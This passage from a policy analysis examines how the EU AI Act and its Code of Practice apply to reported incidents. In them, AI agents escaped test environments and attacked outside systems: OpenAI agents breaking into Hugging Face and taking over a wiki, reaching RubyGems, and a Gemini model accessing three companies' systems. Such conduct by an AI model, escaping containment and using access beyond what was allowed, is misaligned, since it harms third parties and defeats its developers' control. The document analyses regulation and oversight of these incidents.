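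A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. Nobody has to be injured, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits these rules much more easily than California's. OpenAI linked its agents to that attack on July 20, which would put the Code's reporting deadline at July 25.

The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, and sometimes to national authorities. The Code does not require providers to warn victims. It tells providers to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, which partly addresses the risk that a company will avoid a deadline by not investigating.

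### Managed risk and the discretion it leaves

The Code indirectly limits what a model will do. A provider must list in its report to the AI Office the subjects on which it intends the model to refuse instructions, but the provider chooses those subjects. The Code does not forbid any particular answer about nerve agents or malicious software.

This flexibility lets a provider under the Code offer exploits through trusted access to the security testers who need them and refuse them elsewhere. A rule against all help with exploits would block those testers. The provider can also replace a filter as soon as attackers learn to beat it. Samwald and colleagues encourage providers to reduce biological risk without unduly weakening useful medical abilities. However, they set no ceiling on wrongful refusals, so a provider could meet its safety commitments with a filter that also blocks many legitimate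 biologists.

The main drawback is that companies decide much of what counts as safe, and their existing thresholds already differ considerably. One company's biological tier could begin when a model can give a novice modest help, while another's could begin only when a model can give complete instructions that work without an expert.

The Code restrains this discretion more than SB 53 does. A signatory must justify its tiers, keep its framework at least state of the art, and give the AI Office unredacted copies of its framework and nearly complete reports on its models. California mostly relies on what companies publish. The EU's approach could therefore work considerably better, but only if officials reject weak justifications. The public will find it hard to judge whether they do, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic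 risk.

An official list of minimum tiers would reduce the problem and still let providers choose their safeguards. The AI Office could, for example, define how much help to novices always requires a tested filter, and leave each provider to design the filter. It would need to update the definition regularly as better trials appeared.

### What the Commission can do

Since August 2 the Commission has been able to do four things, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out:

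- demand documents and information from a provider;
- evaluate a model, or have independent experts do so;
- order a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU;
- impose fines.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives the Commission unusually strong powers to evaluate models. It can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which helps keep the provider from learning the test questions. But each extra party with access to the weights is another target for thieves, so the evaluators' own security matters a great deal.

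The Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue with a provider before ordering it to act. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. In an urgent case that risks serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding. Before imposing a fine, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

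#### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. At a turnover of €300 million, it is 5%.

These are maximum fines, and the Commission can impose smaller ones, but they are far above California's maximum of $1 million per violation. A provider can also be fined for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*) or for answering one misleadingly.

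Losing access to the EU market could cost a large company more than a fine. If the company with €20 billion in turnover earned a fifth of it in the EU, a ban on all its models there would make it lose €600 million in revenue in less than two months. A ban would also cut off European hospitals, programmers and security teams from the models. The Commission will probably be reluctant to recall a widely used model unless the danger is clear.

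#### The people who enforce the law

The AI Office has few people for this work. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit responsible for using the new powers had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A single dispute over a model's biological abilities could occupy several specialists for months, and more than 30 providers have already received information requests.

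Outside experts can help. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* says the Commission also plans to buy in more capacity for evaluating models and hopes to have it working by 2027. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the law is strong enough but the AI Office needs more money, expertise and political support.

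### From information requests to planned proceedings

The Commission began in late August by sending requests for information to more than 30 providers, some about safety and security and others about copyright and transparency. Most of the requests went to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

Reports of escaped agents soon increased the pressure. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki its agents had taken over, but would not say when the report arrived. According to Soares, the Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report on an incident in May, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a software distribution service. The missing report is probably easier to prove than a badly designed sandbox, because officials need only show that the duty applied and that no report arrived in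 time.

On September 11 a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. A week later Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test. The Commission's panel of scientific advisers held a special meeting on October 9 about losing control of models, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

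On October 14, Euronews revealed the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests to leading providers covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor people's use of models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

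Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. The proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of December 6, the Commission had not opened them. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

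Opening proceedings would allow the Commission to work towards a possible fine, but it would not mean that the Commission had found a violation. The companies could contest its findings.

### Whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing

The companies' strongest defence may be that the Act does not apply, because the break-ins happened during tests. Three provisions are central to the dispute:

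- Article 3(63) leaves out of the definition of a general-purpose model those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.
- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

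#### The case for an exemption

On a plain reading, these provisions favour the companies. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in a closed environment, a common form of testing, and the research prototype responsible for most of the damage was never meant for sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around ideas such as placing something on the market. The Act is therefore a poor fit for a system that nobody outside the company can obtain.

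Another reason for the exemption is that developers need to test dangerous abilities before release, often with safeguards reduced. If the Act's full duties applied to every experiment, companies might test less or move the work out of Europe, and university researchers could face costs they can't afford.

#### The case against it

The Commission replies that the duties for an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act's purpose supports this reading, since a provider can't assess a model properly before release if its duties begin only at release. The Code also commits signatories to managing risk during development.

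But the Commission's argument is much stronger for a model that eventually goes on the market. Its sale makes the developer a provider, and the duties can then also cover the model's earlier training. If a model never goes on the market, there may be no basis for applying those duties to its training.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, suggests another way the Act could apply to unreleased models. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, which may include an unreleased model that its developer uses to write code or do research. On this reading, the research exemption would apply only if the company had developed and used the model solely for scientific research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that the law exempts models they keep in-house.

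Even if this is right, it may not help in the Hugging Face case. Pistillo thinks that testing before a company starts using a model internally probably remains exempt, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. There is also the phrase "in the Union", since a company in California may not be using its prototype in Europe. The provision on putting things into service refers to AI systems, while the duties on systemic risk apply to models, so the Commission would have to connect the two.

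Another argument is that the exception for real-world testing applies because the agents reached the internet and attacked other companies' servers. OpenAI could answer that it never chose to test in the real world. Gori raises a similar problem under the EU's product liability rules, which let a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. Regulators could consider what the company did to prevent the escape as well as what it intended. That seems better, since otherwise a company with a badly built sandbox would be in a stronger legal position than one that openly tested on real websites.

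#### How the arguments apply to different models

| Model | Do the duties apply? |
|---|---|
| On the EU market and used by customers | Yes |
| In testing, then released in the EU | The Commission says yes, but the exemption for testing gives companies an argument |
| Never released, but used for the company's own work | Disputed, and probably dependent on where and how the company uses it |
| Never released and used only in tests | Probably not, unless an escape counts as real-world testing |

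The Hugging Face attack falls into more than one row because GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, played a small part alongside the prototype. The Commission could ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed Sol's risks. It could also ask what OpenAI did afterwards, because the Code requires signatories to update their report on a released model when a serious incident involves that model or a similar one. A case focused on Sol would be narrower than one about the prototype, but much easier to win.

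Sol's involvement may also explain why Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. If the prototype had attacked Hugging Face without Sol, the harm would have been the same, but OpenAI's duty to report it would have been far less certain.

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine began only on August 2, 2026, after the attack. The companies could therefore also object to a fine for anything they did before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure, such as an inadequate risk assessment, continued afterwards.

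A narrow reading of the Act would give developers an incentive to keep their most dangerous models in-house, where they could avoid the duties and outsiders are least likely to notice a problem. A very broad reading would require the Commission to supervise experiments anywhere in the world on models that Europeans may never use. The text gives the Commission a reasonable case for authority over released models, but extending that authority to every prototype would probably require a court ruling or an amendment.

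Legislators could settle the matter by keeping the exemption for contained research but ending it when a model affects outside systems. The developer would then have to report the incident and prove that it had fixed its containment, even if it did not plan to sell the model. California's law already requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using models internally, so a duty that begins before release would not be new to them.

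An amendment would also need to provide a suitable remedy. A recall has no effect on a model that was never on the market, and Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut one model down and moved to another. Pandit suggested that regulators could bar a company's models from using the internet until the company fixed its safety problems. Such an order would directly address the cause of the harm at a company that tests thousands of agents at a time, and officials could check compliance by inspecting the company's network.
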